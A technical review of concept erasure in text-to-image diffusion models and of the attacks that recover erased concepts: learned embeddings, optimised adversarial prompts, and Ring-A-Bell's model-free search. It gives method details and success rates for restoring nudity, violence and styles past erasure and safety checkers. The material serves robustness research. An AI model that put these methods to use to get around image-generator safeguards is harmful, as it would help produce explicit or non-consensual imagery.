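# Adversarial Robustness of Machine Unlearning in Image and Video Generators

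## How a concept is removed from an image generator, and how removal is tested

Concept erasure changes a trained image or video generator so that it stops producing a chosen object, person, artistic style or kind of content. For example, a developer might want a model that no longer draws nudity or a particular singer's face, or one that responds to "a wheat field by Van Gogh" with a wheat field in no particular style. The resulting generator is called an *erased model*. Its *residual capability* is any remaining ability to produce the concept, whether under some input, with some sampling procedure or after a later update.

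Researchers also call concept erasure "machine unlearning", a term from privacy research. There it means removing the influence of particular training examples, for instance when a person demands the deletion of their records. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes the two. What an image model learns is spread through its weights and hard to trace to individual pictures, so concept erasure targets the concept rather than particular training examples.

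### Why developers edit weights

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights anyone can download. Its makers trained it on more than two billion captioned pictures from the web, including those that the dataset's creators had marked as possibly inappropriate. They released the model with a safety checker, a classifier that looks at each finished image and withholds any it flags. Because the code is public, anyone can switch the checker off. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, sent a public image site requests that they knew the checker would block, and the site produced the images.

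Filtering the training data acts earlier and takes far more computation. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of the dataset and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) gave the old and new models the same 4,703 prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of about half. Problems that arise after training, such as an artist's objection, would require another run.

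Editing the finished weights takes little compute by comparison, and it leaves no separate safeguard to remove. This matters most when the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can turn off a filter that sits outside the model. A company that runs the generator on its own servers can keep such a filter out of users' reach. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into internal methods, which alter the model, and external methods, which anyone holding the weights can bypass. Gandikota and colleagues had made a stronger claim in 2023, writing that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Other groups began testing that claim the same year.

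### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to clean up noise. In *latent* diffusion, the kind that Stable Diffusion uses, an encoder first compresses a training image into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent $z$. The training program adds random noise to it, a little or a lot depending on a time step $t$, which gives $z_t$. A large network, the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy latent and the caption $c$ and predicts the noise that went in. Training lowers the squared error of that prediction:

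$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big\|_2^2$$

Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. A random seed fixes this starting noise, so the same prompt with the same seed and settings gives the same picture, and a different seed gives a different picture. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, or embeddings, one for each word or piece of a word. At every step, the denoiser predicts the noise in the current latent and the sampler removes some of it. After perhaps fifty steps, a decoder expands the clean latent into pixels.

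The prompt enters through the cross-attention layers. Each location in the half-finished image produces a query vector, and each embedding $c_i$ produces a key, $k_i=W_kc_i$, and a value, $v_i=W_vc_i$. The layer compares queries with keys and mixes the values according to the match:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. A patch of image that is turning into a horse matches the key for "horse" and takes in that word's value. The denoiser's other layers never see the text, yet they hold visual knowledge too. Gandikota and colleagues looked at two similar pictures of cars, only one of whose prompts contained the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only where the word was present, while self-attention, through which parts of the image influence one another, helped to draw the car in both.

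One more device makes the model follow its prompt closely. During training, the program drops the caption from a random share of the examples, so the denoiser also learns to predict noise with no prompt at all. In classifier-free guidance the sampler runs the denoiser twice at each step, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big]$$

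If the unconditional prediction for one of the thousands of numbers in a latent is 0.2, the conditional prediction is 0.8, and the guidance scale $w$ is 7.5, a common choice, the sampler uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.7. The change from 0.2 to 0.8 is, in effect, the model's estimate of what the prompt adds.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues turned that notion against itself. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs no pictures, only the name of the concept. The aim is to make an image less probable the more strongly the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, associates it with the concept $c$:

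$$P_\theta(x)\propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule rewrites $P(c\mid x)$ in terms of $P(x\mid c)$ and $P(x)$, and a diffusion model already estimates how both of those change with the image: they correspond to its predictions with and without the prompt. The condition on probabilities therefore becomes a target for the denoiser. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which uses ESD as a baseline, writes the training loss out in full:

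$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]\Big)\Big\|_2^2$$

A frozen copy of the original model computes everything inside the large brackets, and training changes only the edited copy. With the earlier numbers (an unconditional prediction of 0.2, a conditional prediction of 0.8 and a strength of 1), the target is 0.2 − (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4. The edited model therefore learns to step away from the concept when a prompt names it.

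Guidance then enlarges that step. If the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −4.3, compared with 4.7 in the original model. The edit trains the model to steer away from the concept when the prompt names it, but the model may still be able to draw it.

ESD comes in two versions, which differ in the weights they train. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits artists' names, since it acts where the text comes in and leaves neighbouring styles mostly alone. ESD-u changes all the other layers and suits nudity, which can appear when nobody asked for it. On the 4,703 prompts, ESD-u at strength 1 cut the 796 images to 134. More strength removed more nudity and did more damage elsewhere, which Gandikota and colleagues measured by asking an image classifier to recognise ordinary objects in the erased model's pictures:

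| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Whole classes of object were harder to erase. Averaged over ten classes, ESD reduced the share of images in which the classifier recognised the erased object from 78.2% to 12.6%. For "church", the share was still 54.2%, as ESD had removed the crosses but left the buildings.

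### Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispense with training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) treats the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ as a lookup from words to visual meaning and rewrites the entries. The developer draws up a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ to preserve. For each concept in $E$ the developer also picks a replacement output $v_i^*$, which is whatever the old matrix gave for some harmless stand-in: "art" for an artist's name, the empty prompt for nudity. The new matrix minimises

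$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\big\|Wc_i-v_i^*\big\|_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\big\|Wc_j-W^{\mathrm{old}}c_j\big\|_2^2$$

The first sum pulls the unwanted names towards their replacements, and the second holds everything on the preserve list where it was. This is ordinary least squares, so a formula gives the best $W$ directly:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}W^{\mathrm{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

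The edit takes less than a minute. With a short list, the matrix can satisfy nearly every term, but as the list grows, the terms begin to conflict and the formula spreads the error among them. In the UCE paper, general image quality held up as the number of erased artists rose to 100 but had collapsed at 500.

Gandikota and colleagues report that UCE reduced nudity by 49% and ESD-u by 64%, but that UCE changed unrelated images less. For single objects, UCE was better at both removing the object and preserving other content. It did worse than ESD at preserving other content when Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erased five of the ten object classes at once and checked the other five. The classifier recognised those five in 78.0% of the original model's images, 41.2% of ESD's and 23.4% of UCE's.

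Both methods change the model's weights. A sampling-time intervention such as Safe Latent Diffusion instead leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the noise prediction during generation, so it stops working if someone removes the code that applies it.

### Who might bring a concept back

In the black-box setting, which gives users the least power, they can only type prompts into a service run by someone else. They can reword a request repeatedly and keep what works, while the operator can add filters, monitor traffic and close accounts. A model that resists reworded prompts may be good enough here even if it retains the erased concept internally.

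In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each small change to the input alters the output. The attacker can use this to search for an adversarial prompt, meaning one that makes the erased model produce the concept, or to optimise a learned embedding, a vector that need not correspond to any word. The attacker can also detach external modules, change the sampler, or train the model further. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, assume white-box access and compare their approach to worst-case testing of image classifiers. A white-box success does not show that an ordinary user would get the same result by accident. But an adversarial prompt is text, so once someone with the weights has found it, others can type it in. A learned embedding only works for people who can feed vectors into the model.

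In this second case, someone who already has the original, unedited weights needs no attack. Erasure can keep a concept from holders of the weights only if the developer erases it before release and keeps the earlier version private. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model used in most of the experiments, are already public, so those experiments are best read as tests of what erasure could do for a future release.

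Developers who mean no harm routinely fine-tune public models on their own material, such as product photographs or a house style. If this training brings back a removed concept, the result is called *concept resurgence*. A filter on suspicious prompts would not catch this, because no one entered a suspicious prompt.

### Counting successes

Attacks are usually measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which a detector finds the erased concept in the output. The same rate measured without an attack shows how well the erasure works on ordinary prompts. Both rates are hard to interpret without the original model's score. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for Van Gogh paintings, and their style classifier recognised Van Gogh in 76% of them. With that classifier, an ASR of 60% on an erased model would mean the attack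 had recovered most of the original model's rate.

The standard prompts for testing nudity removal are the 4,703 Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) mentioned earlier. Schramowski and colleagues drew them from requests by real users. They cover violence, hate and self-harm as well as sex, and many name nothing objectionable. The 134 images that still show nudity after ESD-u can therefore be reported as an 83% reduction from the original model or as a nudity rate of 2.8% across all the prompts.

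Researchers mostly use two detectors to check whether a removed concept still appears in generated images. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives a confidence score for each detection. Q16 classifies images as safe or harmful using CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. For objects, researchers use general image classifiers, and for celebrities, a face detector. Style is the hardest to judge. Gandikota and colleagues asked thirteen people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that an image was by the same artist as five genuine works. The unedited model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists at 3.16, and the average for imitations fell to 1.12 after the model was edited with ESD-x.

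A detector's threshold can change the measured rate of nudity even when the model stays the same. Suppose, in a hypothetical test, that an erased model produces ten images and four contain nudity, so the true rate is 40%. The detector gives those four confidences of 0.85, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.20. It gives 0.55 to a harmless picture of someone in beige clothes, and close to zero to the rest. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector flags four images and the measured rate is 40%, which is correct only because one miss and one false alarm cancel out. The measured rate falls to 20% with a threshold of 0.6, and to 10% with a threshold of 0.8.

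Real detectors behave much like this one. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran NudeNet on Stable Diffusion images whose content they already knew. Of the images NudeNet flagged, 99.58% contained nudity (its precision), but it caught only 56.86% of the images that contained nudity (its recall). Q16 caught 5.78%. These figures imply that if 200 out of 1,000 outputs contained nudity, NudeNet would flag about 116 images and Q16 about 18. The true rate would be 20%, but the reported rate would be 11.6% with NudeNet and 1.8% with Q16.

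The threshold can even decide which method wins. Bui and colleagues scored the same models at four settings and counted the percentage of images with any exposed body part:

| NudeNet threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 5.32 | 2.36 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| UCE | 6.87 | 3.42 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

ESD is ahead at the lower two thresholds and UCE, by a hair, at the upper two.

Totals from different papers are even harder to compare. For the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 detections at a threshold of 0.6, and *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports 209 at 0.75, counting six kinds of body part. The choice of body parts matters as much as the threshold. A comparison in *SAEmnesia* (2025) includes armpits, bellies and feet, which make up 219 of the 424 detections for one older method. Results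 can differ even when the prompts and detector are the same. ESD-u's own paper reports an 83% reduction, but the UCE paper, which has the same first author, reports 64% for ESD-u with the same prompts and detector. Given this variation, the gap between the 15 detections *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports for its own method and the 18 to 23 for recent rivals is too small to be strong evidence that its method is better.

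Detectors can also make the opposite error after erasure. An erased model tends to produce odd, half-censored figures, unlike the images used to calibrate the detector. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet frequently flags censored or non-explicit images as nudity, so they switched to a vision-language model, which can judge a whole scene. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure, in which NudeNet and Q16 classify images as safe when the generator has broken down and produces only noise. The paper's own scheme has four labels, including one for images that are no longer related to the prompt.

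Test results also depend on how many seeds are tried per prompt, because each seed gives a different image. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) compares erasure methods on 200 prompts. Receler fails less often than ESD with one seed per prompt (7 failures to 9), but more often with twenty seeds per prompt, or 4,000 images (251 failures to 212).

### Measuring what survives

A model that draws nothing well would score perfectly on these tests, so researchers also measure *retention*, how well the model still produces everything it was not meant to forget. They usually generate 30,000 images from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and compute two numbers. The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for the prompt and its vector for the image, and higher is better. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the distance between the distributions of features that a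 recognition network extracts from generated and real images, and lower is better.

Both measures are averages over ordinary scenes, such as those in COCO captions, so they can easily miss harm to particular concepts. ESD-u scored a better FID than the model it came from, 13.68 against 14.50, and Gandikota and colleagues suspect that this is because COCO contains no nudity. Yet erasing "French horn" with the same method lowered recognition of the nine other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Bui and colleagues found that such harm falls mainly on related concepts. Removing one breed of dog worsened images of other breeds but not of vehicles. The exceptions were a few things the model had drawn badly from the start, such as oboes, which got worse whatever the target was.

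The CLIP score also cannot replace a detector. Liu and colleagues scored images made with and without the target concept against prompts that did and did not mention it. For nudity and for Van Gogh's style, the ranges of scores overlapped so much that the score could not be used to determine whether the concept was still there.

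## The 2023 tests that searched for inputs restoring an erased concept

Ordinary prompts test only a sample of what a model can still generate after a concept is erased. By the end of 2023, four research groups had developed attacks that search for inputs that restore the concept. In each attack, a program adjusts an input in small steps to bring the model closer to generating the concept. The attacks differ in what the program may change and how much access to the model it needs. Three of them were still the standard robustness tests in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, a paper from June 2026.

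### Concept Inversion

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, started from textual inversion, a technique for personalising image generators. Someone who wants pictures of their own dog supplies a few photographs, and the program invents a new "word" for that dog. The word is really a vector $v$ in the space of text embeddings. The program adjusts it until the model, with $v$ in the prompt, gets good at removing noise from the photographs:

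$$v^*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,v,t)\big\|_2^2$$

Textual inversion uses the same loss that trained the model, but changes only an embedding vector instead of the model's weights. Concept Inversion runs this procedure on an erased model, using pictures of the erased concept. If a vector helps the model denoise Van Gogh paintings, putting that vector in a prompt should make the model generate them.

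The attacker in this test has the erased model's weights and a fair amount of computing power, knows which erasure method the developer used, and can find example pictures of the concept with an image search. Pham and colleagues did not allow the attacker to change the weights, because fine-tuning on enough pictures would teach the model the concept again and make the test trivial.

They attacked all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of on September 19, 2023. Five of these, including ESD and UCE, change the model's weights. Ablating Concepts trains the model to treat the target as a broader or similar concept. Forget-Me-Not trains the cross-attention layers to stop attending to the concept's name. Selective Amnesia trains the model to generate substitute pictures when given the name, such as clowns for an actor, and penalises changes to weights that matter for everything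 else. The other two, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), leave the weights unchanged and steer the sampling away from the concept.

Pham and colleagues generated 500 images of each of ten object classes and ran an image classifier on them. They did the same for Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, using a celebrity detector. The table gives the average percentage of images in which the classifier or detector recognised the erased concept, first when the prompt named the concept and then when the learned embedding replaced the name.

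| Erasure method | Objects: name | Objects: embedding | People: name | People: embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 77.9 | – | 90.9 | – |
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
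| SLD (medium) | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

For ESD, the attack restored objects to about three quarters of the original model's rate. Results varied widely between objects. After Forget-Me-Not, the embedding brought back parachutes in 93.4% of images and gas pumps in 80.4%, but chain saws, churches and English springers stayed at or near zero. Pham and colleagues examined the models that resisted and found that they can produce poor images even when the prompt is unrelated to the erased concept. Cassette players lower every average because the unedited model produced a recognisable one only 6.4% of the time. The 6.2% recovered from ESD is therefore nearly the original rate.

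For artistic style, fifty people rated pictures on the same kind of five-point scale as in the ESD study. The average rose from 1.31 for the erased models to 3.7 with the learned embeddings, higher than the unedited model's score when given the artist's name. This may be because the program learned the embeddings from the artist's actual pictures, which specify a style more precisely than a name does.

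The attack by Pham and colleagues restored nudity in the erased models, raising the average count of exposed body parts from 26 to 171. The unedited model's count was only 100, but the two were prompted differently. The attack put the learned embedding in front of all 4,703 I2P prompts, many of which do not ask for nudity, while the unedited model received the prompts unchanged. The comparison therefore does not show that the attack restored more nudity than the original model could produce.

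Plain textual inversion failed against Negative Prompt and SLD because the steering cancelled the vector's contribution. Pham and colleagues therefore changed the objective for these two, so that the steered prediction had to match the one ordinary guidance would give for the concept. SLD's correction at each step depends on the steps before it, and tracking them takes a lot of memory, so they approximated the correction from a subset of the steps. SLD's strongest setting was the hardest to get around, although it can also turn a picture into something else entirely. Anyone with the code can delete either safeguard, so the last two rows of the table matter less than the five above them.

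These results would mean little if textual inversion could make any model produce any image, so Pham and colleagues tested this in two ways. Using the unedited Stable Diffusion, they tried it on two film characters that appear often in the model's web training images, Sonic and Miles Morales, and two that appear rarely or never, Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving zeros out of one model's training data. In both experiments, textual inversion did much worse on what the model had not learned.

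### Erasure as an input filter

Pham and colleagues concluded that the erasure methods were acting as input filters. When a developer erases a concept by its name and tests the model on that name and similar prompts, the concept appears to be gone, but other inputs may still produce the same pictures.

UCE shows how this can happen. Take the simplest case, in which the developer redirects one name $c$ to a harmless output $v^*$ and preserves every direction at right angles to $c$. The least-squares solution is then the old matrix plus a correction:

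$$W=W^{\mathrm{old}}+\frac{(v^*-W^{\mathrm{old}}c)\,c^{\top}}{\|c\|^2}$$

The name itself gives $Wc=v^*$, as intended. For an embedding $u$ at right angles to $c$, the correction vanishes because $c^{\top}u=0$, so $Wu=W^{\mathrm{old}}u$. The rest of the network determines whether any such $u$ produces a Van Gogh, and Concept Inversion amounts to a search for one that does. ESD has a similar gap, since its loss uses only the prompt that names the concept and doesn't directly penalise the model for drawing the concept when given some other vector.

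If erasure only blocks some of the inputs that produce a concept, as the filter account holds, then an input that still produces the concept in the erased model should also work in the original model. Pham and colleagues learned embeddings on models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased, then fed them into the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generated images in his style. They took this as further evidence that erasure had moved the concept to different inputs without removing it.

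Transfer in the other direction is much weaker. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested ten everyday classes such as cats and trucks. They included Receler, an erasure method whose training already involves adversarial prompts. The figures are the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased object:

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
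| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |

The middle row confirms the 2023 result, with higher rates. The embeddings in the bottom row worked well in the original model, where the program learned them, but less well in the erased models. A likely explanation, consistent with the filter account, is that a search in the original model can settle close to the object's ordinary name, which is where the erasure acts. A search in the erased model has to find an embedding outside that blocked region. When Weng and colleagues added slight noise to the example pictures to make the learned embedding drift in meaning, the rates in the bottom row rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE, as one would expect if the drift carried the embedding out of the blocked region.

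Pham and colleagues applied the filter account to all seven methods they tested, but later work has narrowed its scope. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found that methods that make the concept less likely whatever the prompt resist learned embeddings far better, but damage unrelated concepts more. The account has held up for the more common methods, and *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) summarizes recent findings as showing that erased concepts are often suppressed rather than removed.

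In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also conclude that erasure mostly cuts the link between words and pictures. But they optimised the starting noise instead of the prompt, and found that with enough freedom they could make even a randomly initialised network, which had learned nothing, reproduce a target picture. Recovery alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its knowledge. This objection applies less to Concept Inversion, because one word embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 adjustable numbers, while the starting noise has more than 16,000. The experiments with film characters and digits point the same way, but Pham and colleagues reported them through sample images, without success rates.

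### Turning a classifier into an attack

Zhang and colleagues' attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, searches for text instead of a free vector. It adds a few tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the text encoder's vocabulary, to an existing prompt. The attack starts from a target image $x$ that shows the erased concept and searches for a prompt $c'$ that makes the erased model produce something similar.

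The obvious approach would be to generate a picture for each candidate prompt and compare it with the target, which is slow and hard to optimise. Zhang and colleagues instead used the fact that a diffusion model can also classify images. Suppose the candidate labels for $x$ are the prompts $c_1, c_2, \dots$ By Bayes' rule,

$$p(c_i\mid x)=\frac{p(c_i)\,p(x\mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p(x\mid c_j)}$$

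If all the labels are equally likely beforehand, the $p(c)$ terms cancel, leaving only $p(x\mid c)$, the probability that the model produces this image from that prompt. A diffusion model cannot easily compute this number, but its denoising error on the image, given the prompt, can stand in for it:

$$E(c)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\big\|_2^2$$

A prompt that describes the image well helps the model and lowers the error. Treating $p(x\mid c)$ as proportional to $e^{-E(c)}$ gives the classifier:

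$$p(c_i\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}}$$

If the only two labels are "a painting by Van Gogh", with an error of 40, and "a photograph", with an error of 42, the Van Gogh label gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. If its error fell to 38, its probability would rise to 98%.

For the attack, the adversarial prompt $c'$ becomes one of the labels, and the program tries to make the erased model, with weights $\theta^*$, assign the target image to it. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-E(c')}$ gives

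$$p(c'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{E(c')}\sum_{j}e^{-E(c_j)}}$$

where the sum now runs over the rival labels only. That sum does not depend on $c'$. Whatever the rivals are, the only way to raise the probability is to lower $E(c')$, so the program never has to choose any rivals or compute their errors. The whole problem reduces to

$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c',t)\big\|_2^2$$

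Zhang and colleagues reach the same formula through an upper bound (Jensen's inequality), then show that using the bound doesn't change the solution when there are two classes. The factored form shows that the same is true with more classes, as long as the rival classes stay fixed.

UnlearnDiffAtk uses the same loss as Concept Inversion but searches a different space. Concept Inversion learns one vector from a set of pictures and reuses it in any prompt, and that vector doesn't have to match a real token. UnlearnDiffAtk starts a new search for each prompt, using one target image, and must replace its vectors with real tokens after each adjustment.

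Prompting4Debugging (P4D), which Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, developed at about the same time, also searches for real tokens but compares two models. The original model, with weights $\theta$, receives a prompt $c$ that produces the unwanted content, and the program looks for a prompt $c'$ that leads the safeguarded model to the same noise prediction:

$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c',t)\big\|_2^2$$

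UnlearnDiffAtk uses the known noise in place of the original model's prediction, so it doesn't need to run a second network. The target image can come from any source. When Zhang and colleagues made their target images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4, the success rate against ESD fell from 76.1% to 73.9% for nudity and stayed at 60% for churches.

### Results by erasure method

Zhang and colleagues used 142 I2P prompts for nudity, 50 prompts for Van Gogh's style and 50 for each of four objects. The attack success rates are in percent. For style, an attack succeeded if the classifier ranked Van Gogh first among 129 styles.

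| Erased concept | Erasure method | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 20.4 | 69.7 | 76.1 |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 10 | 54 | 56 |
| | Ablating Concepts | 12 | 68 | 77 |
| | UCE | 62 | 98 | 94 |
| Church | ESD | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 52 | 98 | 96 |
| Parachute | ESD | 4 | 48 | 54 |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 46 | 100 | 100 |
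| Tench (a fish) | ESD | 2 | 28 | 36 |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 42 | 96 | 100 |
| Garbage truck | ESD | 2 | 20 | 24 |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 40 | 98 | 98 |

(The 77% for Ablating Concepts cannot be exact, as 50 prompts only allow even percentages.)

ESD resisted attack best on style and objects but lost most of its protection against nudity. Of the 142 nudity prompts, 29 produced nudity without an attack, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 79 of the other 113. The attack's success rate was 97.9% against Forget-Me-Not and 82.4% against SLD at its strongest setting. On two larger sets, with 756 prompts for violence and 727 for illegal activity, success rates were between 63% and 87% across the three methods. The 94% rate against UCE for Van Gogh's style overstates the attack's effect, because 62% of the images showed the style without an attack.

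The style results also depend on how strict the classification criterion is. If Van Gogh only has to be among the classifier's top three predictions, ESD's rate rises from 16% without an attack to 76% with one.

UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D are close in strength. Their results against ESD differ by nine prompts out of 142 for nudity and one out of 50 for Van Gogh. They differ more clearly in running time, with UnlearnDiffAtk taking about a quarter less. On one workstation graphics card, it took 26 minutes per prompt for the I2P concepts, 39 for style and 31 for objects, compared with 35, 51 and 44 for P4D. At 26 minutes each, attacking all 142 nudity prompts takes about 62 hours.

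In a control reported in the appendix, Zhang and colleagues added random text to the nudity prompts, with as many tries as the optimised attack had steps. This alone raised the success rate against ESD from 20.4% to 57.8%. Random text therefore achieved about two thirds of the optimised attack's gain without gradients, a target image or access to the weights. For nudity at least, ESD's weakness has a lot to do with how easily extra words disturb it.

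### Searching without the model

In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) objected that P4D requires an attacker to have both the safeguarded model and the original, with architectures similar enough for their noise predictions to be comparable. Their alternative, Ring-A-Bell, uses only a text encoder $f$, such as the public one from CLIP, and does not use the model under attack.

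It begins with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, for instance a violent scene and the same scene at peace. Subtracting one embedding from the other and averaging over $N$ pairs gives a vector for the concept in general:

$$\hat c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(P_i^{\,\mathrm{with}})-f(P_i^{\,\mathrm{without}})\big]$$

The program adds a multiple of $\hat c$ to the embedding of an ordinary prompt. It then searches for a string of real tokens whose embedding is closest to the sum. Since tokens are discrete, it uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in each round and recombines them.

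Hsu and colleagues tested the attack on 95 nudity prompts from I2P. Against ESD, the success rate rose from 12.6% with the original prompts to 35.8% with the attack. It reached 55.8% when a prompt counted as a success if any of three versions of the attack worked. Stable Diffusion's safety checker reduced that last figure to 22.1%. On the 250 violence prompts, the checker reduced the success rate against ESD only from 86% to 84%.

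Some of this increase is unrelated to erasure. The same prompts raised the unedited model's nudity rate from 52.6% to 93.7%, so Ring-A-Bell worked partly by making the requests more explicit. A later test by Weng and colleagues separates this effect from the recovery of erased concepts, because their unedited model generated the requested object about 95% of the time with or without the attack. Ring-A-Bell still raised the rate from 26.5% to 66.7% for ESD and from 18.5% to 36.9% for UCE, but barely changed it for Receler (15.0% and 14.8%).

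### How much a white-box result says about risk

Weng and colleagues say white-box access is rarely realistic. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, agree that it is rare in practice but consider such attacks essential for stress-testing. Details of the experiments also suggest that the success rates overstate the danger. Zhang and colleagues kept each prompt's original random seed and guidance scale, which a user of a hosted service often cannot set. The attack takes roughly half an hour of computing per prompt. Someone who has the weights can instead fine-tune the model, a shortcut that Pham and colleagues had to rule out to make their test interesting.

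P4D is the least realistic of the four as a threat, since the attacker must already have an unrestricted generator. It makes more sense as a tool for developers, who have both models, and Chin and colleagues present it that way. They argue that a model should not be able to produce such content, even if a person is unlikely to type the prompt.

Concept Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk need only the erased model and some example images, so they realistically test a model whose developer publishes only the erased weights. Their results contradict the claim by Gandikota and colleagues that ESD withstands users who have the weights. The results are much less informative about a service that keeps its weights private.

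Adversarial prompts found on one model can threaten others, including closed services. Chin and colleagues found that most prompts discovered on ESD also worked on other safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion, with success rates ranging from 62% on a version with a negative prompt to 97% on one with SLD. They then took prompts that had worked on all four of their safeguarded models and tried them on newer or closed systems. The prompts succeeded 56% of the time on Stable Diffusion XL, 31% on Midjourney and 9% on DALL·E 3, which rejected some of them.

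UnlearnDiffAtk prompts also work less often on models that differ more from the one used to find them. Prompts that Zhang and colleagues found on ESD worked 82% of the time on a Forget-Me-Not model built from the same Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 39% of the time on one built from version 2.0. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports a related problem with SDXL-Turbo, a faster and more recent generator. On SDXL-Turbo, UCE ranked among the best methods against UnlearnDiffAtk prompts despite doing poorly on ordinary prompts, while a method that had done well on ordinary prompts fell behind. The paper attributes this to the attack transferring poorly between models. If so, a good score against prompts found on another model is weak evidence of robustness, and testers have to run a new search on each model.

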